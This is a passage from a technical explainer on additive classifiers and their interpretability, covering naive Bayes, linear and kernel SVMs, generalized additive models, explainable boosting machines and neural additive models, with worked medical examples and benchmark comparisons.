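The question "What if this feature weren't there?" can mean two things, and one of Poulin and colleagues' ExplainD examples shows that the two answers can differ. In the example, a protein has the feature "transmembrane", meaning that it spans a cell membrane. Proteome Analyst finds such features by searching a database for the three most similar proteins and collecting terms from their entries.

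In this classifier, "transmembrane" contributes +2.69 when present and −2.16 when absent. Ignoring the feature replaces 2.69 with 0, so the score falls by 2.69. Switching it to absent replaces 2.69 with −2.16, so the score falls by 4.85. Only the switch reverses the decision, so the protein's original score was between 2.69 and 4.85. A biologist who doesn't trust the database entry should ignore the feature, but one who has found that the protein doesn't span a membrane should switch it to absent, because the feature's absence is also evidence.

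Ignoring a feature in naive Bayes removes only that feature's term from the sum. To leave out feature j, we add up the probabilities of all its possible values. Within each class these sum to 1, so the ratio P(x_j | +) / P(x_j | −) becomes 1/1, whose logarithm is 0. The other terms don't involve x_j, so they stay the same. Retraining the classifier without the feature gives the same result, because the counts for each term involve only that term's own feature and the class. In logistic regression, removing a feature and retraining generally changes the remaining weights.

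In naive Bayes, the natural reference for every feature is therefore an unknown value. If the reference were "absent" instead, "transmembrane" would contribute 4.85 rather than 2.69.

A missing value can also be informative. Ridgeway normally skips a missing feature, but if a feature is often missing, he suggests treating "missing" as another value with its own weight. For parolees with no recorded offence, that weight is −0.04.

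### Measurements on a continuous scale

Counting works for categories, but hardly any two patients have exactly the same temperature to several decimal places. One solution is to sort measurements into bins, as Becker and colleagues do. Gaussian naive Bayes instead fits a bell curve to each feature in each class. With means μ₊ and μ₋ and standard deviations σ₊ and σ₋, the term for feature j is

f_j(x_j) = log(σ₋ / σ₊) + (x_j − μ₋)² / (2σ₋²) − (x_j − μ₊)² / (2σ₊²)

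The formula is quadratic in x_j, but it contains no other feature, so the classifier is still additive. If the two standard deviations are equal, the x_j² terms cancel and the curve is a straight line with slope (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ².

Suppose temperatures average 38.5 °C with a standard deviation of 1.0 in pneumonia patients, and 37.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 in everyone else. The temperature term is −1.8 at 37 °C and +7.2 at 39 °C. At 35 °C it is +1.2, so a very low temperature counts as evidence for pneumonia. This can happen even if no pneumonia patient in the data had a low temperature, because the wider bell curve for pneumonia is higher at both extremes.

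Extreme values can also produce absurd confidence. At 41 °C the term is 28, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by more than a trillion based on one thermometer reading. A chart would accurately show the term as an enormous bar, which should make a doctor suspicious of the fitted curves.

### More than two classes

With several classes, naive Bayes computes a score for each class c:

g_c(x) = log P(c) + log P(x_1 | c) + ... + log P(x_m | c)

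The posterior probability of class c is e^(g_c) divided by the sum of e^(g_k) over all classes k, where g_c is the score of class c. The denominator combines all the features, so neither the probability nor its logarithm is generally additive. Subtracting one class's log probability from another's cancels the denominator and leaves the difference between their scores. This difference, called a contrast, is again a prior term plus one term per feature.

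Szafron and colleagues use contrasts to explain one protein's classification. The two most probable labels were "transport and binding proteins", at 0.774, and "cellular processes", at 0.188, so the first label led by about 2 in base-2 logarithms. The term "inner membrane" occurred in 32 of 291 training proteins with the first label and 6 of 357 with the second, so it contributed 2.7 to the contrast. Without that contribution, "cellular processes" would have led.

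A made-up diagnosis shows what goes wrong with probabilities. A doctor considers flu, a cold and bronchitis equally likely. Finding A is ten times rarer with a cold than with either of the other two illnesses, and finding B is ten times rarer with bronchitis than with either of the other two. The patient has both findings.

| | Before | After A | After A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of flu against a cold | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
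| Log-odds of flu against bronchitis | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Log-odds of flu against either | −0.69 | −0.10 | 1.61 |
| Probability of flu | 33% | 48% | 83% |

When flu is compared with one disease at a time, A adds 2.30 against a cold and nothing against bronchitis, whatever the order. When flu is compared with both diseases together, A adds 0.60 if the doctor counts it first and 1.70 if it comes second. It adds less when counted first because ruling out a cold doesn't help flu much while bronchitis is still possible.

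Možina and colleagues handle several classes by drawing a separate nomogram for each class against all the others combined. Their formula is additive because it assumes that the features are also independent within the combined group. This assumption makes it a different classifier from naive Bayes with separate classes. In the example, merging a cold and bronchitis into "not flu" would lower the probability of flu from 83% to 62%.

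Comparing the predicted disease with every other one separately is impractical when there are thousands. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, propose narrowing the classes down in stages. An explanation might show why the classifier favoured viral over bacterial diseases, then why it favoured flu over the other viral ones. Each stage shows the prior log-odds and a weight of evidence for each feature or group of features. If the classes have no natural grouping, the algorithm looks for a split that is strongly supported by the evidence and keeps about half the classes, so narrowing a thousand classes to one takes roughly ten stages.

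When a comparison involves a group of classes, as in the row for flu against either disease, a feature's weight can again depend on the order in which the features are considered. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues calculate each feature's weight given the features before it, so the weights add up to the right total, but they acknowledge that the order can change individual weights. In naive Bayes, only a stage that compares two single classes is guaranteed to give the same weights in any order.

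Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested the method with ten machine-learning practitioners, who used it to explain how a random forest sorted news articles into six categories. A random forest doesn't calculate the probabilities of features within each class, so the method has to estimate them with a separate model. Most participants answered the questions successfully, but some struggled with prior class probabilities. The researchers cite psychological research suggesting that log-odds are a natural unit for people, yet these practitioners rated their familiarity with log-odds ratios at an average of 3.2 out of 7. A chart for doctors or parole officers should probably show a probability beside the total and explain the prior in plain language.

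## Why is a linear SVM additive, and what changes with a kernel?

A linear support vector machine (SVM) is additive because its score is the sum b + w_1 x_1 + ... + w_m x_m. Naive Bayes also produces a sum, but it estimates each term from one feature's counts. An SVM's training algorithm chooses all the weights together to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes, without estimating probabilities. Many SVMs replace the weighted sum with a more flexible formula called a kernel, and whether the score is still additive depends on the kernel.

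### Weights from a few training cases

Give each training case i a label y_i, which is +1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones. The boundary between the classes is where the score g(x) equals zero. Training an SVM means minimizing

½(w_1² + ... + w_m²) + C(ε_1 + ... + ε_n)

under the condition that y_i g(x_i) ≥ 1 − ε_i, with ε_i ≥ 0, for each of the n training cases. The first part favours small weights. The gap between scores of −1 and +1 has width 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so smaller weights give a wider gap. The number ε_i measures how far case i falls short of a score of 1 on its own side, and the constant C sets the penalty for falling short.

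At the solution, every weight is a sum over training cases:

w_j = α_1 y_1 x_1j + ... + α_n y_n x_nj

Here x_ij is the value of feature j in training case i, and each α_i is between 0 and C. Cases beyond the gap on the correct side have α_i = 0. The cases with α_i above zero are the support vectors.

Five made-up patients are enough to train a small pneumonia classifier. Temperature is measured in degrees above 37 °C, and oxygen saturation in steps of five percentage points below 98%. A runny nose is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

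| Patient | Temperature | Oxygen | Runny nose | Pneumonia | α | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | 1.5 | −1 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 3 |

The temperature weight is 1, the sum of 0.5 from patient A and 0.5 from patient C. The oxygen weight is also 1, from B and C. The runny nose weight is −1, the sum of 0.5 from C and −1.5 from D, and the bias is 0. For the patient from the first example, with a temperature of 39 °C, a saturation of 93% and a runny nose, the bars are 2, 1 and −1, and the score is 2.

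Retraining without patient E would give the same classifier. Retraining without patient B would raise the temperature weight from 1 to 1.33. B's temperature was normal and adds nothing to the sum for that weight, but removing B would change all the α values. So a user can't trace one weight of an SVM to its own set of training cases.

Khatami and Schultz (2019) explain in *Open-Box Training of Kernel Support Vector Machines* that the weights also depend on the units of measurement. Rescaling a feature distorts the space in which the algorithm measures the gap. Suppose there are only two training patients, and the one with pneumonia is one degree warmer and has one percentage point less oxygen. Temperature and oxygen then each contribute 1 point to the difference between the patients' scores. If a nurse had recorded oxygen in tenths of a percentage point, temperature would contribute 0.02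 and oxygen 1.98. Each chart would be correct for its own classifier, but the choice of units would have decided which feature mattered. To avoid this, people usually put all the features on a common scale before training.

### From a distance to a probability

An SVM's score, g(x), is a scaled distance from the boundary. Moving a case one unit directly away from the boundary changes its score by ‖w‖, so the distance is g(x)/‖w‖. In the example, ‖w‖ is √3, or about 1.73, so the patient with a score of 2 is about 1.15 from the boundary. That distance mixes degrees with oxygen steps, so it has no physical meaning, and it isn't a probability either.

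Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, converts the score into a probability by fitting a logistic regression with the score as its only input:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(A + B g(x)))

The two constants A and B are the same for every case. Taking log-odds gives

log [p / (1 − p)] = (A + B b) + B w_1 x_1 + ... + B w_m x_m

This is still a bias plus one term per feature. B multiplies every bar, so the order of the features stays the same. With A = −0.5 and B = 1.5, the example patient's bars become 3.0, 1.5 and −1.5. The log-odds are 2.5, a probability of 92%.

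However, Platt scaling can move the point at which the two labels are equally likely. With these constants, the SVM labels a patient with a score of 0.2 as having pneumonia, but Platt scaling gives a probability of only 45%. A chart that shows both the label and the probability should include an explanation of the mismatch.

In *Application of irregular and unbalanced data to predict diabetic nephropathy*, Cho, Yu and colleagues (2008) used this conversion to show doctors what drove predictions of kidney damage. They computed 184 features from the records of 292 people with diabetes. Linear SVMs combined with feature selection worked best of the methods they compared, so using an additive classifier did not hurt performance on these data. With 39 features, the probability that a patient who developed the disease scored higher than one who didn't was 0.969. They also observe that doctors had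 kept using logistic regression, despite its weaker predictions, because it gives them more information about each input.

### Logistic regression and its relatives

Logistic regression doesn't need the conversion, because its score is already in log-odds. It assumes that p = 1 / (1 + e^−g(x)) with a linear g, so p / (1 − p) equals e^g(x) and the log-odds are g(x). Logistic regression and a linear SVM therefore have scores of the same form but choose the weights differently. Logistic regression maximizes the probability of the training labels, so each case adds log(1 + e^(−y_i g(x_i))) to the total penalty. In an SVM, each case adds C times max(0, 1 − y_i g(x_i)), which is zero once the case is beyond the gap. The logistic penalty gets small but never reaches zero, so patient E would have some influence.

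Three other classic methods also have linear scores:

- Linear discriminant analysis fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, with the same covariance matrix S (the table of how the features vary together) for both. The squared terms cancel in the log-odds, leaving the weights w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages. If each class has its own covariance matrix, products of features generally remain, and the result is a quadratic discriminant.
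- The perceptron goes through the training cases one by one and adds y_i x_i to the weights whenever it misclassifies case i. Its weights are therefore also a weighted sum of training cases.
- A neural network without hidden layers computes one weighted sum of the inputs for each class. The difference between two classes' sums is additive, as in naive Bayes.

If S has no covariances between features, linear discriminant analysis has the same weights as Gaussian naive Bayes with standard deviations that are equal across classes. The only difference between the two models is that linear discriminant analysis also corrects for correlations between features.

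### The same data, different contributions

Naive Bayes and a linear SVM are both additive, but they can differ in how much a feature counts even when trained on the same data. The blog post *Nomograms* (2006) describes naive Bayes as an aggregate of many logistic regressions with one variable each. This is exact for a yes-or-no feature, where the difference between the "present" and "absent" terms is the weight a logistic regression would give that feature if it were the only one. In an SVM or a full logistic regression, the weight instead reflects what a feature adds when the others are already in the sum.

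Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without. The thermometer shows a fever in 80 of the patients with pneumonia and 20 of those without. A nurse also notes whether each patient feels hot to the touch, and in both groups the note matches the thermometer 90% of the time. Once we know the thermometer reading, the note adds no information about pneumonia.

| | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
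|---|---|---|
| Fever, present minus absent | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Hot to the touch, present minus absent | 2.09 | 0 |
| Probability of pneumonia with both | 92% | 80% |

Of the 90 patients with both signs, 72 had pneumonia, so 80% is correct. Naive Bayes counts much of the same evidence twice. A linear SVM also gives the nurse's note a weight of zero here, if C is large enough that fitting the data matters more than keeping the weights small.

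Poulin and colleagues saw a shift like this when they used ExplainD to compare the two methods on protein data. The term "inner membrane" ranked first in the naive Bayes classifier but fourth in the SVM. The most likely reason is that a database entry that mentions the inner membrane often contains other words that point to the same class. Ranks should be compared rather than bar lengths because naive Bayes bars are in log-odds and SVM bars are in units of scaled distance. Each rank describes how a particular classifier uses the term, so a biologist shouldn't treat it as a finding about proteins.

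### What a kernel does to the sum

Substituting the formula for the weights into the linear score shows that an SVM compares a new case x with the support vectors:

g(x) = b + α_1 y_1 K(x_1, x) + ... + α_n y_n K(x_n, x)

In this formula, x_1 to x_n are whole training cases. For a linear SVM, K(x_i, x) is the sum of the products x_ij x_j over all features. The training algorithm uses only the values of K, so a programmer can replace this sum with another similarity measure, the kernel, and get a curved boundary. Poulin and colleagues did not resolve how to explain such SVMs.

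The score is certain to be additive if the kernel is itself a sum with one part per feature, K(x_i, x) = k_1(x_i1, x_1) + ... + k_m(x_im, x_m). Collecting the parts that involve feature j gives its contribution:

f_j(x_j) = α_1 y_1 k_j(x_1j, x_j) + ... + α_n y_n k_j(x_nj, x_j)

No other feature of the new case appears in it. The table shows five kernels for two features, where z is a support vector and γ is a positive constant.

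| Kernel | K(z, x) | Is the score additive? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | z_1 x_1 + z_2 x_2 | Always |
| Histogram intersection | min(z_1, x_1) + min(z_2, x_2) | Always |
| Sum of one-feature RBFs | e^(−γ(x_1 − z_1)²) + e^(−γ(x_2 − z_2)²) | Always |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | (z_1 x_1 + z_2 x_2 + 1)² | Only if the products cancel |
| RBF | e^(−γ(x_1 − z_1)²) × e^(−γ(x_2 − z_2)²) | Generally not |

*Linearized Additive Classifiers* (2011) lists histogram intersection among several additive kernels useful in computer vision, where programs compare images by their distributions of low-level features. With this kernel, each f_j is piecewise linear, and its slope changes at the support vectors' values for feature j.

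In *Support Vector Machines for Additive Models*, Christmann and Hable (2010) prove that adding one-feature kernels gives a valid kernel whose SVMs are always additive. Standard SVM software can train these SVMs without modification. In a simulation with two features and an additive target, a sum of one-feature RBF kernels did better than the ordinary two-feature RBF kernel with 500 or 2,000 cases, and the two were comparable with 10,000. This is only modest evidence about classifiers, because the task was to predict a number rather than a label and they didn't tune the settings. They also fitted an additive SVM to 3,082 rents in Munich. They estimated that being in one of the city's best areas, rather than a standard area, adds 3.46 marks per square metre to the median rent of a flat of any size or age.

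The degree-two polynomial kernel brings in products. Expanding the square gives

1 + 2z_1 x_1 + 2z_2 x_2 + z_1² x_1² + z_2² x_2² + 2z_1 z_2 x_1 x_2

Every term except the last depends on at most one feature of x. In the full score, the coefficient of x_1 x_2 is twice the sum of α_i y_i x_i1 x_i2 over the support vectors. If the positive and negative contributions to this sum cancel, the coefficient is zero and the SVM is additive. Two classes on concentric circles are a natural example, because x_1² + x_2² is enough to separate them.

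The RBF (radial basis function) kernel is a product with one factor per feature. The SVM's score is a sum of many such products with positive and negative weights. Taking the logarithm would separate a single product into one term per feature, but it doesn't separate the weighted sum. A single support vector at (0, 0) is enough to show the interaction. As each feature goes from 0 to 1, the kernel's second difference is 1 − 2e^−γ + e^−2γ, or (1 − e^−γ)². This is positive for every γ above zero, while an additive function's second difference would be zero.

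Writing each factor k_j as 1 + (k_j − 1) separates the interactions from the rest. For two features,

k_1 k_2 = 1 + (k_1 − 1) + (k_2 − 1) + (k_1 − 1)(k_2 − 1)

*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives this expansion for any number of features, with the score written as a constant plus terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on. The paper uses it to compute exact Shapley values, and *QuadraSHAP* (2026) does the same for text classifiers with 5,000 features. Leaving a feature out means replacing its factor with 1, which treats the new case as a perfect match for every support vector on that feature. Generally, no real value could match them all at once. The method needs no background data, but its reference is harder to explain to a doctor than a reference value such as 37 °C.

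The expansion also shows that a small γ makes the interaction terms small relative to the one-feature terms. For a support vector that is one unit away in each feature, a one-feature term has size 1 − e^−γ, and a pair term has the square of that size. With γ = 2 these are 0.86 and 0.75, so the interaction is nearly as large as the separate effects. With γ = 1/128 they are 0.0078 and 0.00006. A small γ makes a wide kernel, in which similarity fades slowly with distance. The α values can amplify or cancel these terms across support vectors, so the kernel's width alone doesn't determine how large the model's interactions are.

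### Nomograms for SVMs

*Nomograms for visualizing support vector machines* (Jakulin, Mozina and colleagues, 2005) extended the rulers used for naive Bayes and logistic regression to SVMs. According to Cho and colleagues, the method requires a kernel that can be split into one term per feature. The software calculates each feature's part of the score, applies Platt scaling, and draws the resulting log-odds contributions as rulers. If the contributions are nonlinear, it draws curves, which show an effect that rises in both directions more easily than a straight ruler can. In the paper's nonlinear model of sick horses, for example, the risk of death rises steeply as the pulse moves away from 50 beats a minute or the temperature from 38 °C.

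The method also handles kernels with interactions between two features, but the user must first group the values of one of them into categories. Anyone who wants to avoid interactions can train with an additive kernel, such as the localized RBF kernel in *Nonlinear support vector machine visualization for risk factor analysis*. Neither option helps with an ordinary RBF SVM that a hospital already uses.

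To explain existing machines without changing the kernel, Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, expand the score into one-feature terms, two-feature terms and a remainder of all terms involving three or more features. Their chart shows each one-feature term as a coloured bar and each two-feature term as a coloured square, but leaves out the remainder. The reader converts the colours to points and adds them up. The chart is exact for a linear kernel, for a polynomial kernel of degree two, and for any of their kernels when there are only two features.

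In other cases, the user has to check the remainder before trusting the chart. Van Belle and colleagues compare the remainder's range with that of the full score and count how often the truncated score gives the same label as the SVM. The table shows this agreement on training data. The circles and the checkerboard are artificial problems with three features, one of them irrelevant.

| Data | Kernel | Same label |
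|---|---|---|
| Two circles | RBF, γ = 2 | 41% |
| Two circles | RBF, γ = 1/128 | 100% |
| Checkerboard | RBF, γ = 1/16 | 56% |
| Checkerboard | Polynomial, degree 4 | 99% |
| Iris flowers | RBF, γ = 1/32 | 98% |
| Diabetes | RBF, γ = 1/128 | 100% |
| German credit, three features | Polynomial, degree 3 | 99% |

Both RBF machines for the circles classified every test case correctly. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held back from training, had favoured γ = 2. The chart for that machine was worse than guessing. Its remainder had a correlation of −0.993 with the interaction between the two relevant features, so large terms were cancelling each other. The machine with the wider kernel was just as accurate, and its chart worked. Van Belle and colleagues therefore recommend the widest kernel or the lowest polynomial degree when several settings perform about equally well.

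A wide kernel isn't always accurate. When two classes were wound around each other in a spiral, only a narrow kernel classified them well, and no setting made the remainder small. On the checkerboard, the chart failed even though the RBF kernel was fairly wide. Its C of 100,000 allowed very large α values, which probably amplified the higher-order terms. The polynomial machine was easier to chart and more accurate, classifying 96% of test cases correctly against 91% for the RBF machine.

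Passing the test doesn't make a machine additive, because the chart still contains two-feature terms. In the diabetes machine these terms were small, so the bars alone explain most of the score. In the German credit machine they could outweigh a bar and reverse a feature's apparent effect. For example, one applicant wanted to borrow 10,000 over 35 months. Extending the loan to 50 months lowered the duration bar by 0.84 points, but it raised duration's interaction with the bank balance by 0.73 and its interaction with the loan amount by 0.89. The longer loan therefore improved the applicant's score by 0.78, and advice based only on the duration bar would have been wrong.

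The number of squares is another limit. Seven features have 21 pairs, which fit on a page, but the 184 features in the kidney study have 16,836. Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, in *The partial response SVM*, reduce the number of terms by fitting a second model. They set every feature to its median, then vary one or two at a time and compute the Platt-scaled log-odds of an RBF SVM. This gives a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair. These become the inputs of a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

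On the diabetes data, the new model kept 7 of the 28 terms in Van Belle and colleagues' chart. Its probability of ranking a woman with diabetes above one without it was 0.806, against 0.801 for the original SVM. On the credit data, it kept 18 of 21 terms, and the corresponding probability was 0.754, against 0.757 for the original SVM. The new model's probabilities also matched the observed outcomes better on both datasets. Its chart describes only the new model exactly, so a bank that kept using the original SVM for its decisions couldn't use the chart to explain them.

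## Which models with curved feature effects are still additive?

Additive models can have curves of any shape. Several training methods produce these curves directly, so a hospital that wants such a model doesn't have to extract them from an SVM. The most common methods build each curve from a spline, a collection of small decision trees or a neural network.

### Spline curves

A generalized additive model connects its sum of curves to the outcome through a link function:

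link(μ) = b + f_1(x_1) + ... + f_m(x_m)

Here μ is the expected outcome. For a yes-or-no label, μ is the probability of "yes", and the usual link is log(μ / (1 − μ)), so the sum is in log-odds, as in logistic regression. For a numeric outcome, such as the length of a hospital stay, the usual link is the identity, which leaves μ unchanged. For counts, a log link is common, and it makes the features' effects on μ multiply.

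The traditional curve is a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write it as a weighted sum of P fixed basis functions:

f_j(x_j) = c_1 b_1(x_j) + ... + c_P b_P(x_j)

Most splines use cubic pieces, but this example uses straight ones because they are easier to follow. Temperature has two basis functions, max(0, x − 37) with weight 1.0 and max(0, 36 − x) with weight 1.5. The curve is 0 between 36 °C and 37 °C, 2.0 at 39 °C and 1.5 at 35 °C, so a low temperature no longer counts as evidence against pneumonia.

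Since the basis functions are fixed, the algorithm only learns their weights, as if each basis function were a feature in a logistic regression. With many basis functions, the curve can fit noise in the training data, so the algorithm adds a penalty for roughness, typically a multiple of the integral of f_j''(x)². A very large penalty forces every curve to be a straight line, which makes the model linear.

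Most software sets the height of each curve by centring it, which means subtracting the curve's average over the training cases and adding that average to the bias. If the temperature curve averages 0.4, centring lowers its height at 39 °C from 2.0 to 1.6 and raises the bias by 0.4.

Backfitting, the original way to fit these models, estimates one curve at a time. When the model predicts a number, backfitting starts with flat curves and the average outcome as the bias. For the first feature, it subtracts the bias and the other features' curves from the outcomes, then fits a centred curve to what remains. It does the same for each other feature and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing.

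Suppose a hospital has records of ten patients. Four had neither a fever nor low oxygen and stayed 3 days each. One had only a fever and stayed 5 days, one had only low oxygen and stayed 6, and four had both and stayed 8. Fever therefore adds 2 days and low oxygen adds 3. Backfitting approaches those values as follows:

| Round | Days added by fever | Days added by low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 1.92 |
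| 2 | 2.65 | 2.61 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 2.03 | 2.98 |

In the first round, fever's estimated effect includes much of the effect of low oxygen, because most patients with one had the other. The later rounds remove this double counting. It would remain in naive Bayes, which estimates each feature separately.

To fit a classifier, backfitting needs an outer loop that repeatedly converts the labels into numerical targets on the log-odds scale. Doohan and colleagues note that newer software can instead maximize a penalized likelihood, which includes the roughness penalty.

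### Boosted stumps

Boosting adds decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees. If every tree is a stump, meaning it has a single split, the finished model is additive. A made-up pneumonia classifier with six stumps and a bias of −0.5 illustrates the curves of such a model.

| Stump | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 35.5 °C? | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Temperature below 38.0 °C? | −0.4 | 0.6 |
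| Temperature below 38.8 °C? | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Oxygen saturation below 91%? | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Oxygen saturation below 95%? | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Runny nose? | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The first three stumps add up to the temperature curve. At 39 °C, all three answers are "no" and the sum is −0.1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.3. Repeating this for every range of values gives one step function per feature:

| Feature | Value | Contribution |
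|---|---|---|
| Temperature | below 35.5 °C | 0.3 |
| | 35.5 °C to just under 38.0 °C | −0.7 |
| | 38.0 °C to just under 38.8 °C | 0.3 |
| | 38.8 °C or more | 1.3 |
| Oxygen saturation | below 91% | 1.7 |
| | 91% to just under 95% | 0.5 |
| | 95% or more | −0.5 |
| Runny nose | yes | −0.6 |
| | no | 0.4 |

For the patient with a temperature of 39 °C, a saturation of 93% and a runny nose, a doctor looks up contributions of 1.3, 0.5 and −0.6. Adding these to the bias gives a score of 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 67%. If the temperature were 37.5 °C, its contribution would be −0.7 and the probability would fall to 21%. At 35 °C, the contribution would be 0.3 and the probability 43%.

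Because temperature's contribution changes in steps, it is the same at 41 °C as at 39 °C, while a rise from 38.7 °C to 38.8 °C adds a full point. Real models contain hundreds or thousands of stumps, so their steps are smaller and closer together.

A tree can have more than one split and still fit into this scheme, as long as every split uses the same feature.

### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses boosted trees to build one curve per feature. For each feature in turn, the algorithm fits a small tree that uses only that feature and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. Over thousands of these small steps, it repeatedly adjusts each curve to account for what the others leave unexplained, much as backfitting does. The trees are no longer needed after training, because a table of each curve's heights gives the same predictions.

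An EBM isn't necessarily additive, because the standard software, InterpretML, also adds terms that depend on two features unless the user turns them off. According to *BAM*, the default number of these interactions is five times the number of features. A hospital that needs one contribution per feature has to set the number of interactions to zero.

The curves are also not always easy to interpret. In *BAM*'s EBM for the Titanic, the curves for age and fare are so irregular that it is hard to see a trend. The age curve still gives the exact contribution of age for a 34-year-old, but a historian would struggle to tell whether a sudden drop between two neighbouring ages reflects something that happened on the ship or noise in the data.

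### Neural additive models

In a neural additive model, each curve is a small neural network with one feature as its input. An ordinary network mixes all the features in its first layer, but a neural additive model combines them only at the end, by adding the separate networks' outputs and a bias. For several classes, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate network for each combination of class and feature. The difference between two classes' scores is therefore additive, as it is in naive Bayes.

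*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses networks with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. Each network has about 6,400 adjustable numbers and produces a single curve. The units are ReLUs, so the curve consists of straight segments. Training adjusts all the networks together, which lets the model correct for overlap between features.

People usually show these curves to users by evaluating each network at a sample of input values and plotting the results. Bassan and colleagues warn that the sample can miss a narrow peak or dip. A feature whose contribution looks positive everywhere in the plot might have a dip deep enough to reverse the label. An EBM doesn't have this problem, because its table lists every step.

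### What it costs to forbid interactions

A fair way to measure how much leaving out pair terms hurts predictions is to train the same kind of model with and without them. *BAM* does this for EBMs on six datasets, and also tests linear models and XGBoost, whose trees can combine any features. Nearly all the models ran with default settings, and the scores are averages over five splits of the data. The table shows three of the datasets, where the models predict people's income bracket (Adult), house prices (California Housing) and the number of bicycles rented in an hour (Bike Sharing).

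| Dataset and measure | Linear | EBM, curves only | EBM, curves and pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (AUC, higher is better) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| California Housing (error, lower is better) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Bike Sharing (error, lower is better) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On Adult, the curves alone do as well as XGBoost, so leaving out interactions doesn't measurably lower the AUC. On the other two classification datasets, Titanic and Diabetes, adding pair terms raised the AUC by only 0.008 and 0.002. But pair terms reduced the error by 16% on California Housing and by half on Bike Sharing.

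Commuting probably explains the Bike Sharing result. On working days, rentals peak around 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., while on days off they peak around the middle of the day. An additive model has to use the same hourly curve for both. Part of the gap may also come from the scale. These models predicted the number of rentals directly, so rain has to lower the prediction by the same number at 3 a.m. as at 6 p.m. With a log link, rain would lower it by the same percentage, which is more plausible, but the model would still predict commuting peaks on days off.

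Refaeli and colleagues made a similar comparison with neural additive models, treating each dataset as a classification problem. They tested on a single split of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Test cases | Accuracy, curves only | Accuracy, with all pairs | More cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 4,128 | 86.2% | 88.9% | 110 |
| COMPAS | 1,056 | 66.5% | 67.4% | 10 |
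| Heart Disease | 61 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 0 |

California Housing is again the dataset where interactions matter. The gain on COMPAS, which is about whether defendants reoffend, could easily be luck.

Six datasets are too few to show how common each situation is, and the larger benchmarks measure slightly different things. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were the most accurate, and linear models were among the weakest. In classification, EBMs had only a slight lead and most methods overlapped, so curves may offer little over logistic regression for many classifiers. Naive Bayes was the exception and did poorly on most datasets. It is additive too, so its weakness comes from how it estimates the terms.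 The study has no unrestricted model to compare with, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring additivity.

Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared generalized additive models with neural networks on 430 datasets. Neither type was consistently better, though neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more cases or more features, an advantage that shrank over time. This is evidence that additive models can match neural networks mainly on small problems, because they counted 2,800 cases as a large dataset and ten features as many. The findings also depend on what the original researchers chose to try. Results from the same paper were very similar, which suggests that how a team prepared its data and tuned its models mattered a great deal. Most papers didn't report those details well enough to check.

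The strongest competition now comes from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables. They take a new training table as input and make predictions without further training. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that ranks these models alongside older methods and adds new ones as they appear. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a leaderboard of 99 entries on the benchmark's 51 datasets. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that the ratings use the Elo system from chess, with a random forest at default settings fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means a model should win on about ten datasets for each one it loses. For each listed model, the last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, averaged across datasets.

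| Model | Elo | Reduction by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, a foundation model | 1,859 | 8% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,411 | 17% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear | 988 | 34% |

All the models except TabPFN-3.5 were tuned, and each combined several trained versions. By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat the EBM on about 97%. But the last column suggests that LightGBM usually wins by a small margin. On a dataset of German credit applicants, for example, *TabArena* reports an AUC of 0.787 for the EBM and 0.795 for CatBoost, another boosted-tree method. In predicting the strength of concrete, the EBM had an error of 4.37 and CatBoost had an error of 4.21. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

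The EBM in this leaderboard probably contains pair terms, because the software adds them by default. A model with curved feature effects but no pair terms would probably rate somewhere between the linear model and the EBM. A strictly additive model is therefore likely to be less accurate than today's best foundation models on most tables, and testing both on one's own data would show by how much.

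### Adding pairs of features

The smallest step beyond additivity is to allow terms that depend on two features:

g(x) = b + the sum of all f_j(x_j) + the sum of chosen f_jk(x_j, x_k)

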